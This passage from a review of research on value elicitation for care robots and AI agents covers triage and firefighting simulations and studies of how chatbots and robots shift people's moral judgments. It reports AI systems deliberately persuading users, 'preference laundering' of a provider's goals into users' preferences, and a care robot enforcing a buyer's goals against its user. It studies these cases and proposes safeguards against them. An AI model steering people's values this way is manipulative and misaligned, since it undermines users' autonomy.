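| Correct choices | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen scenes like those used for the questions | 84% | 70% | 61% |
| Scenes with new objects, constraints or settings | 87% | 85% | 81% |

CLIPR's lead was statistically significant except over GATE in the new kinds of scene. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with CLIPR, and 97 per cent agreed that its rules represented their preferences.

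Hyk and Saisubramanian state that CLIPR assumes stable preferences and corrects mistakes in the elicitation, not changes of mind. The check in step 4 could block a genuine change. Suppose the woman puts safety first in 40 decisions that depend on this pair, then privacy first in the next 10. A rule that puts privacy first matches only 10 of her 50 judgments, whereas the old rule matches 40, so the system keeps the old rule. A designer could test new rules only on decisions made since the change, or ask her to judge a few older cases again. The system also needs feedback on every decision, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just struggled to reach the bathroom.

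*Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) proposes a system that would let people change individual reasons. The system represents each person's reasons and the robot's observations as arguments. Each argument has a base score for its importance, which software can derive from a person's stated ranking. The software then calculates how strongly the arguments support each option, and the robot chooses the option with the strongest support.

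At the bathroom door, the woman's wish to be left alone would count against the robot coming in, and her husband's worry about a fall would count for it. If she gets a walking frame that keeps her steady, she can add that as an argument without changing how much she values privacy. If she comes to value privacy more, the software can raise the base score. An earlier paper on the framework, *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), shows mathematically that either kind of change can alter the robot's choice without retraining.

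Civit and others have applied the framework to a robot that assesses frailty in older adults, but the framework can't yet revise the ordering. Civit lists a method for updating base scores from a user's correction as future work, along with studies in which people try the system. Civit also plans for the robot to work out how a correction would affect its later decisions, warn the user and wait for confirmation. The woman could then learn that raising the score for privacy would also keep the robot outside when she has fallen, and decide whether to confirm the change.

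## Keeping the robot from changing the person's values

Warning the woman that ranking privacy higher would keep the robot outside after a fall gives her a fact she needs, but it may also talk her out of a change she had good reason to make. Any explanation from the robot carries the same risk, because it explains its actions in terms of the ordering it already has. If it tells her every week that it came in because her safety comes first, she may start to agree and say so at the next interview.

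This kind of drift is easy to mistake for success. Suppose the robot's choices matched her answers in 12 of 20 test cases in spring and in 18 of the same 20 in autumn. Either the robot has learned from her or she has moved towards the robot. The family can find out which by keeping a record of both the robot's choices and her answers from spring. If the robot still makes the same 20 choices in autumn, all of the improvement came from changes in her answers.

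A robot can change a person's values even if its designer doesn't intend it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that learn from people and work with them will affect their preferences, and that leaving this influence out of the model doesn't solve the problem. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system that learns someone's preferences treats that person differently, which changes the person's behaviour and then their preferences. For example, a robot that learns that the woman accepts help will offer it more often. She then walks alone less, and after some months walking alone may matter less to her.

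Someone may also gain from the drift. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences. For example, a care provider liable for falls would benefit if its clients came to rank safety first.

### When influence is acceptable

A robot could avoid influencing the person only by keeping quiet. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, counts all human communication as influence and notes that much of it is beneficial. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible preference change from manipulation, though people disagree about which changes are permissible.

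On one view, influence is acceptable if it works by giving the person new facts that are true and relevant. If the robot tells the woman who sees its camera pictures and she then asks it to stay out, few people would object. But a selection of true facts can mislead. A robot that mentions every near-fall but never the mornings when she managed well pushes her towards valuing safety more, without telling her anything false.

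On another view, the test is whether the person endorses the change after thinking about how it came about. This depends on meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues, as its title suggests, that designers can't prevent manipulation without knowing them. The woman might be glad that a talk about hip fractures made her more careful, but angry to learn that she gave up walking alone because the robot had offered its arm 40 times. But an influence strong enough to change her priorities may also change how she feels about the change. An interviewer should therefore ask her early on how she would and wouldn't want the robot to change her mind.

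A third approach is to judge influence by how it works, ruling out pressure and mere repetition. If the robot asks "Are you sure?" four times and the person gives in, she has changed her answer without learning anything. Repetition isn't always wrong, because someone with a poor memory may need to hear about the camera again. A rough test for unacceptable influence is whether she would have changed her answer just as readily if the robot had given no reason.

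These views can conflict. A vivid, accurate description of a broken hip gives her relevant facts, but it may persuade her mainly by frightening her. The robot is in her home every day and has far more opportunities to influence her than an interviewer does, so it seems reasonable to require its explanations to pass all three tests.

### How far a conversation can move moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion by a chatbot. The 53 participants, mostly students, rated eight events, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot had instructions to push the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was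 below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated all the events again 14 to 16 days later.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

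The shifts were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the shifts grew stronger, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasion. That is possible, but they didn't directly ask participants whether they had noticed it.

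The design also allows other explanations for the shift. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral condition can't rule this out because its average started near the middle, though Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis does. People in the neutral condition also didn't spend five minutes thinking about the event, so some of the shift may have come from reflection. Most importantly, this chatbot was built to persuade, so its effect can't be used to estimate the effect of a neutral explanation.

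*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a robot that explains itself from a fixed ordering. It used one language model programmed with deontological principles and another programmed with utilitarian ones. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the models, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged them again. Each group's judgements moved towards its model's principles and changed little on the other set. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each set of principles. Two weeks later, they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

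Both groups discussed the same dilemmas, so reflection alone can't explain why they moved in different directions. The woman would hear much less from her robot in a week, but she might hear from it for years.

### Whether the reasons do the pushing

If reasons cause the shift, a robot could reduce its influence by explaining less. The evidence on this is mixed. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas. Some participants first heard answers from a scripted, recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice gave answers that most people would reject. Participants conformed considerably more when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it gave only an answer (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations). With reasoning, they conformed about as much as another group did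 to six actors who all gave the same answer.

People also seem to have meant the answers they gave aloud with the reasoning voice. Only 2.6 per cent of those answers differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 56 per cent with the human majority.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found no such effect of reasons. When ChatGPT advised pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, 70 per cent of those who read an argument thought pushing was right, compared with 77 per cent of those who read only the advice. The original experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, had found that ChatGPT argued for or against such a sacrifice depending on how the researchers worded the question. So a robot that comes in without a word may still influence the woman, because coming in shows her which option it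 favours.

Even a question can influence people. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a man tells a robot to steal a cash box. The robot either asks whether he means the green box or the red one, or answers that stealing is forbidden. People who saw the robot ask the question considered the theft more permissible than those who saw it refuse. Nobody rated the theft without seeing a reply, so the refusal may have strengthened people's objection to stealing rather than the question weakening it. Still, "Shall I come in with the camera on or off?" presupposes that the robot may come in, so an interviewer should first establish whether it may.

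### Advice from robots

Two experiments used physical robots. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), each of 17 participants sat between two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant chose which of two words better described a set of images representing a value. The robots then announced their own choices, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

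| Who disagreed with the participant | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| Both robots | 22.73% (15 of 66 trials) |
| Only the robot that linked images to human experience | 2.83% (3 of 106) |
| Only the robot that described how images looked | 1.02% (1 of 98) |
| Neither | 0% |

The counts, calculated from the published percentages, are small, and several changes may have come from the same person. The researchers had also picked images that fitted both words about equally well, so changing an answer mattered little, and no one faced a moral dilemma. Still, the result suggests a risk for a household with several devices. If the robot and a care app both use the same stored value ordering, the woman may feel outnumbered even though their answers come from a single source.

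Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied people who knew their adviser well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in command exercises with either a Furhat robot or a human assistant. They then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war, from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). After this first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. They then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

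After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. After the second advice, 28 of these 30 changed their choice again, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had been at first, and only one finished less protective.

No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choices even without it. The advice to protect civilians always came last, and it was closer to what most cadets had believed at the start. The study therefore can't show whether opposite advice cancels the effect of earlier advice or whether the cadets returned to their own view when someone gave them a reason to.

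### Resistance to a machine's moral input

Many people in these experiments didn't change their minds. Half the cadets kept their choice after the first advice, and in Venerina and colleagues' experiment, participants who heard the voice give no reasons tended to dismiss it as badly trained. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, but it didn't affect every decision, and particularly not those based on negative emotions. The woman's dread of a machine in the bathroom is such an emotion, so it may be hard to argue her out of it.

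People also say they would rather not ask a machine for ethical advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. Those who hadn't seen any advice preferred a human expert to ChatGPT in 72.6 per cent of cases. People who read both pieces of advice preferred the human's in 53.2 per cent of cases when they knew the source and in 46.3 per cent when they didn't. The first group chose an adviser and the others chose the more useful text, so the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may partly reflect the different question. According to *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, people resist letting AI judge their morality partly because they overestimate how unusual their own moral views are and expect the AI to get them wrong.

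Distrusting an AI does little to protect people from its influence, however. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," yet as a group the cadets followed the robot as often as the human. In Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 young adults judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a ChatGPT argument against their own answer. They reversed their judgment 32 per cent of the time in one dilemma and 37 per cent in the other. General trust in AI didn't predict who would reverse their judgment. People who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it, and in the bridge dilemma, so were older adults with lower cognitive functioning.

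Some of them might have reversed anyway, since people often contradict themselves on close cases. But the robot's explanation is most likely to determine how the woman ranks two values when she is unsure of their order, so the interviewer should record how sure she is of each answer.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to ask the woman what the robot should have done, and which value should have come first, before the robot explains anything. In four studies, Teng, Lyu, Tossell, Pusceddu and their colleagues recorded a first answer, so they could measure any shift. Their participants still shifted, so recording a first answer can reveal influence but doesn't prevent it. None of the studies included people who gave no first answer, so we can't tell from them whether committing to one makes people less easily influenced.

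The robot can then describe consequences without recommending an order: "If privacy comes first when you can't stand, I stay outside, and you may wait longer for help. If safety comes first, I come in with my camera." The machine always favored one side in the experiments on advice and persuasion, so those experiments don't show how much a plain description would influence people.

Describing the alternative with equal care means giving each ordering the same number of advantages and drawbacks, and changing which one comes first from round to round. To check the wording, the interviewer can ask several people who don't know the robot's current ordering to guess it from the text. If most of them guess correctly, the text probably favours it. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side, but their experiment showed them one after the other, so it tests this recommendation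 only indirectly.

Asking the person again after a delay helps if she gave in to end an awkward conversation. It helps much less if the robot persuaded her, because the shifts that Teng and Lyu and their colleagues measured lasted two weeks. An answer that stays the same for two weeks may still result from the robot's influence, so it needs to be compared with what she said before the robot's explanation.

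For that comparison, the log should contain her first answer, the exact explanation, her answer afterwards and her answer after the delay. A care provider with many clients could use such logs to measure how much its explanations influence them. In a random half of the reviews, the robot would explain itself only after the client had answered a second time, so every client would still get an explanation. Suppose each half contains 100 cases in which the client at first disagreed with the robot's ordering. If clients adopt the robot's ordering in 34 cases when they hear the explanation before their second answer, and in 18 cases when they hear it afterwards, the explanation accounts for about 16 changes per 100 cases.

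Those 16 people may have learned something or may have been steered, and we can't tell which from the count alone. The interviewer can show each person both of their answers and the explanation they were given in between, and ask why their answer changed. If a person names a fact they hadn't known, the robot may need new scores rather than a new ordering. If they can't think of a reason, the interviewer should offer to restore the old answer, though they can still keep the new one.

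## A tested case: simulated triage with elicited values

The triage study by van der Waa and colleagues is one of the few experiments that have taken people through several steps of the procedure with the same agent. Seven health professionals answered four questions about which patients to prioritise, and a simulated agent then allocated hospital beds according to their answers.

### Patients, beds and agents

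In November 2020, each professional spent about two hours as the doctor in a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The professionals had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. There were too few beds, and patients who waited for a decision got sicker. The screen showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and marital status. The professionals rated the realism of both the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100.

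Everyone completed four rounds of 16 patients in the same order, except for one person who missed the third because of a technical fault:

1. The professional worked alone.
2. An agent gave advice, and the professional decided.
3. The agent divided the patients. It kept the ordinary decisions and passed on the morally salient ones, such as two patients with equal scores and one free bed. The professional could change this division.
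4. The agent decided everything. The professional could watch and ask for explanations but couldn't intervene.

The advice in the second round came from the choices of ten people who weren't medical experts. The professionals nevertheless thought it represented what doctors in general would do, and many changed their decision when the agent disagreed. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best."

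### Four questions and a scoring rule

Before the third round, the professionals answered four questions about which patients should have priority. They could favour people under 60 or older people, medical staff or everyone else, men or women, and people with or without children. They could answer "no priority" to any of the questions.

The agent started from a base score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for moderate and 1 for mild. For each priority the professional had stated, it added 0.25 if the patient met it and subtracted 0.25 if the patient didn't. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

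Suppose a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical staff and parents, but to neither gender. The table shows what happens to two patients, and what changes if the professional drops the priority for parents.

| Patient | All three priorities | Without the priority for parents |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill nurse of 45, no children | 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25: ward | 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5: intensive care |
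| Severely ill patient of 70, no children, not medical staff | 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25: ward | 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5: intensive care |

With all three priorities, the severely ill patient loses intensive care and gets the same score as someone much less ill. Without the priority for parents, both patients qualify for intensive care. If only one bed is left, the autonomous agent gives it to whichever patient comes first, so the nurse might get it.

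### Whether a respondent could have foreseen this

A professional who knew the rule could have worked out these results, but the answer options mention neither symptoms nor points. Someone who chooses "prioritize patients with children" may mean only that a parent should get the last bed over an equally ill patient without children. But under the rule, every childless patient loses points, regardless of who else is waiting.

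The effect of one answer also depends on how many other priorities the person has stated:

| Priorities stated | Who moves up a level of care | Who moves down |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two | Patients who meet both | Nobody |
| Three | Patients who meet all three | Patients who meet none |
| Four | Patients who meet at least three | Patients who meet none |

If a professional states only one priority, it never changes anyone's level of care, though it could still decide which of two patients gets a bed. Adding a third priority makes it harder for the nurse to reach intensive care, because meeting two of the three isn't enough. Probably no one could guess this from the questions.

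The designer could have shown the professional the results before the agent used them. With the three priorities in the example, there are 24 kinds of patient (three levels of symptoms, and two possibilities each for age, profession and children). The professional's answers change the level of care for only four of them. An interviewer could read those four back in a minute, for example: "A severely ill patient of 60 or over who has no children and isn't medical staff will go to the ward. Is that what you want?"

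The rule also doesn't use a value ordering. Every priority counts for 0.25, so a professional can't rank age above family. The questions are about patients' characteristics, and the same answer can reflect different values. One person may favour under-60s because they have more years to live, and another because they are more likely to survive intensive care. For the second person, fitness might be a better guide than age, but the agent's rule ignores fitness.

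Still, under the rule, no combination of answers moves a patient by more than one level. An agent that receives its priorities as a written instruction may have no such limit. In a demonstration of *ALIGN* (2025), a tool for steering language models towards chosen attributes, a model had to choose whether to treat a thief first or a less badly injured person who had tried to stop the thief. It chose the thief by default, but chose the other person when instructed to give weight to moral desert. This one example shows that a stated priority can override medical need, but not how often that happens.

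### Control, responsibility and discomfort

With the advising agent, the professionals felt in control and responsible for the patients, although they found the work strenuous. Their average rating for responsibility was 4.58 out of 5, and it fell slightly to 4.16 when they shared the work with an agent. Five of them had trouble keeping an overview when sharing the work. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because they could no longer use any bed the agent filled. The other two relied on the agent because they had seen it follow their answers. Everyone liked being able to overrule its division of the patients.

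All seven participants were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent and stressed that they couldn't overrule it. They didn't feel responsible for its decisions, and one no longer felt part of a team. The paper variously reports that three, five and all seven preferred the advising agent, but six ranked the autonomous agent last. The seventh favoured it only if a human could overrule it.

Distrust doesn't explain this discomfort. Some professionals said the autonomous agent had followed their answers, and some said they trusted it because they understood its reasoning. But none felt that answering the four questions had given them control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which didn't study moral values, similarly found that people still checked the system's work or refused its help in 79 per cent of the trials in which they rated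 their trust as high.

The autonomous agent always came last, after up to 48 patients, so tiredness or the contrast with the earlier rounds may have added to the discomfort. The study had seven participants and no comparison group, so it can identify a problem but can't measure how common it is.

### Who read the explanations

In the autonomous round, five professionals read explanations and two seldom did. One of those two said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Of the five who read them, two asked for an explanation only when they disagreed with a decision, and the other three were generally curious. They rated the explanations 3.67 out of 5 for helping them understand what caused the agent's decisions.

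In the earlier rounds, the professionals used explanations only occasionally, mainly because of time pressure, though afterwards all of them called the explanations useful. Some wanted pictures instead of text. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that too much trust also reduced use, since people who already rely on an agent see little reason to check its reasoning. If so, the people whose trust most needs correcting may not read the explanations.

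All seven professionals felt they had learned more about the autonomous agent by watching it than by reading. In the scout game described earlier, by contrast, players who only watched learned very little about the scouts' goals. The professionals may have found the agent's priorities easier to recognise because they had supplied those priorities. But nobody tested whether they could predict the agent's next decision, so they may also have overestimated what they had learned.

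### One elicitation, used twice

The 2021 paper's discussion names "iterative value elicitation" as one of the two control mechanisms it evaluated, but the professionals answered the questions only once. The agent used their answers in the third and fourth rounds, the last two of the experiment. Nobody revised an answer after reading an explanation or saw how an agent with revised answers would behave.

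The study therefore proposed that explanations improve the next elicitation but didn't measure whether they do. The professionals had no chance to use elicitation to correct anything, which may be one reason it gave them no sense of control. A second round of questions might have changed that, or they might still have wanted to be able to overrule the agent.

In their discussion, van der Waa and colleagues suggest another type of explanation, left for future research, for controls whose effects come later. The agent would simulate what it would do after a proposed change and show the human the result. For example, a professional about to drop the priority for parents would see that both the nurse and the 70-year-old patient would then qualify for intensive care.

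### A larger triage study with a different rule

Largely the same group repeated the experiment with more people and numerical measures. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, recruited 21 people without a medical background, aged 27 on average. They took part in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. Each participant had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients per round. Everyone worked alone first and then used the three agents in random order, which removed the problem of the autonomous agent always coming last.

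After the first round, participants answered up to two questions about each of four characteristics. The first asked whether the characteristic should count when intensive care beds are scarce. If they said yes, the second asked in which direction, for example whether people under 60 should be more or less eligible than people over 60. Software immediately turned the answers into a personal agent, and again nobody revised their answers later.

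The new agent also started with a base score of 3, 2 or 1 for symptoms. It then scored the patient from −1 to +1 on each of five characteristics (the four from the questions, plus fitness) and added the average to the base score. Intensive care now required 3 points and the ward 2, so any negative average moved a severely or moderately ill patient down a level, but a patient moved up only by scoring +1 on all five characteristics.

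If the two patients from the earlier example have average fitness, the rules compare as follows:

| Patient and answers | 2021 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse of 45, all three priorities | 2.25: ward | 2.0: ward |
| Nurse of 45, no priority for parents | 2.5: intensive care | 2.2: ward |
| Patient of 70, all three priorities | 2.25: ward | 2.5: ward |
| Patient of 70, no priority for parents | 2.5: intensive care | 2.7: ward |
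| Patient of 70, no priorities at all | 3.0: intensive care | 2.9: ward |

The last row is the most troubling. If a participant said that age shouldn't count, the agent still counted it, because it fell back on the study's triage guidelines, which favour younger patients. The 70-year-old patient then lost 0.1 points for age and, as a result, didn't get intensive care. A participant who wanted the guidelines to decide might accept this, but one who objected to using age at all would have given the same answer.

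### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three parts and measured each one.

| Part | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control: feeling in control | Four statements about overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, plus satisfaction with four decisions picked at random | No significant difference between the rounds |
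| Normative control: the team follows outside guidelines | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse considered compliant | 54 per cent overall; highest when human and agent shared the patients |
| Moral control: the team follows the person's own values | +1, 0 or −1 for each decision, depending on whether it fitted the participant's answers | Close to zero in every round |

Only normative control differed clearly between the rounds. Participants who had advice or shared the work followed the guidelines more often than the autonomous agent did, and more of their simulated patients survived. The autonomous agent did no better than participants working alone. The published F statistic implies that team type accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation in compliance that remains after allowing for differences between participants, a large effect.

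The paper itself gives effect sizes only for how believable people found the task, which was lower with the autonomous agent than with the advising agent (0.41) or when the work was shared (0.32). People also liked the task least with the autonomous agent and felt the least moral load (how much the moral side of the decisions weighed on them).

According to the abstract, participants could exercise more control with the other two agents, but their self-rated control did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that there was no difference. The effect size (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, calculated from the published statistics) is 0.11 for self-rated control and 0.17 for moral load, which did differ significantly. A somewhat larger sample might have made both significant. The statements were also a poor test of feeling in control, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A participant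 can agree that patients received a good distribution of care while feeling that the agent did it all.

The result for moral control matters most for value elicitation. The researchers attribute it to their questions, which they think were too abstract to make people reflect or feel anything. They would now use vivid situations or long conversations instead.

That may explain why participants' own decisions didn't match their answers, but it can't explain why the autonomous agent scored −0.14, because that agent used the answers in its calculations. Part of the reason may be how the researchers scored decisions. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one home counted as −1, even if the patient was only mildly ill and didn't need a bed. The swap test proposed earlier for the home-care robot would be a better measure.

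Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that control exercised in advance seems to contribute little to meaningful human control. Their data support the narrower conclusion that this scoring rule did worse than people who could react to events. Many participants saved intensive care beds for sicker patients who might arrive later, which the agent wasn't programmed to do. The agent also moved patients down a level for any negative total, which may have lowered its compliance. A better rule based on the same answers might have narrowed the gap.

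### Autonomy and explanations in simulated firefighting

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested the shared arrangement with 72 people, most of them aged 25 to 34. In two simulated fires, a robot searched 14 offices for victims. Decisions included whether to send in firefighters and whether to put out a fire before evacuating people. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the participant, who could take over any decision or hand it back.

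The predictions came from a survey in which 54 other people rated similar situations. For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, the formula was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim far from the source, the decision's sensitivity is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. Each participant worked with two robots. One passed every decision above 3.5 to the human, including this one, which came to 71 per cent of decisions. The other passed only decisions above 5 to the human, or 19 per cent, so it made this one itself.

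| Measure | Less autonomous robot compared with the other | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morality | Higher | 0.36 |
| Trust in its ability | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Stated agreement with how it divided the decisions | Higher | 0.33 |
| Share of its allocations that participants left unchanged | Higher | 0.63 |
| Meaningful human control, out of 100 | 50.6 against 46.9 | 0.26 |

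Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. So people's trust and behaviour can respond to a robot's autonomy even when many of them can't say what has changed. The person who sets up a home-care robot should therefore tell the woman how much the robot decides on its own.

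Part of the difference between the two robots' scores for meaningful human control follows from how the researchers defined the score. For *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) had asked five experts how to measure such control. The 2025 score is the lowest of five component scores, which include understanding the robot and intervening at the right moments. Participants lost points with the more autonomous robot if they failed to take over decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5, but with the less autonomous robot they could get full marks for intervention by doing nothing.

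The participants also belonged to one of three groups. One group got only basic information about each decision, another also saw how much each feature contributed to the decision's sensitivity, and the third saw possible good and bad consequences of both options. People who saw consequences changed the robot's allocation more often (effect size 0.34), mainly by taking decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did this more as decisions became more sensitive, but the other two groups did not. Seeing feature contributions made no significant difference compared with getting only basic information.

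Verhagen and colleagues conclude that explaining consequences leads people to take on more moral responsibility. Some participants mentioned responsibility as a reason for taking over. But a list that mentions possible deaths may also simply alarm people, and the takeovers didn't measurably improve the rescue. Explanations had no significant effect on trust or the score for meaningful human control.

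This gives some support to the 2021 proposal to explain consequences, but the participants could act immediately on what they read. Under supervised autonomy, they would have had to remember it until the next elicitation and use it to give a better answer. This study couldn't test that step either, because the robot's model contained nothing about the participants' own values.

### What simple simulations can show about robots

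The rules in these studies are so simple that anyone can calculate what the agent will do with every kind of patient. This makes it possible to tell a bad answer from a bad rule, as with the patient of 70, which would be much harder with a robot whose planner is a language model. A simulation can also expose people to shortage and time pressure without hurting anyone. The wish to overrule the agent appeared under these conditions, and it may well carry over to physical robots because it concerns who decides rather than what the machine looks like.

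However, the simulations leave out much of what is difficult about robots. The triage agent received each patient's symptoms as one of three labels, but the home-care robot has to judge from camera images whether the woman can stand. The robot also has to carry out its decision, so it may choose correctly but still arrive too late or bump into her.

Using a physical robot solves only some of this. Pusceddu and colleagues had two real robots in the room, but their participants were students and researchers who worked in the same building.

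The people who gave the triage agent its priorities also weren't the patients. The woman decides about her own safety, and she may disagree with whoever bought the robot. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests a questionnaire about how well a system seems to share a person's values. In one of its six scenarios, a medical care robot enforces the buyer's health goals against the user's will. The 601 participants only saw the scenarios on a screen, but a triage or home-care experiment could use the same conflict with people who interact with the agent.

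The simulations also moved much faster than most home care, so they tell us little about whether people read explanations when they have time.
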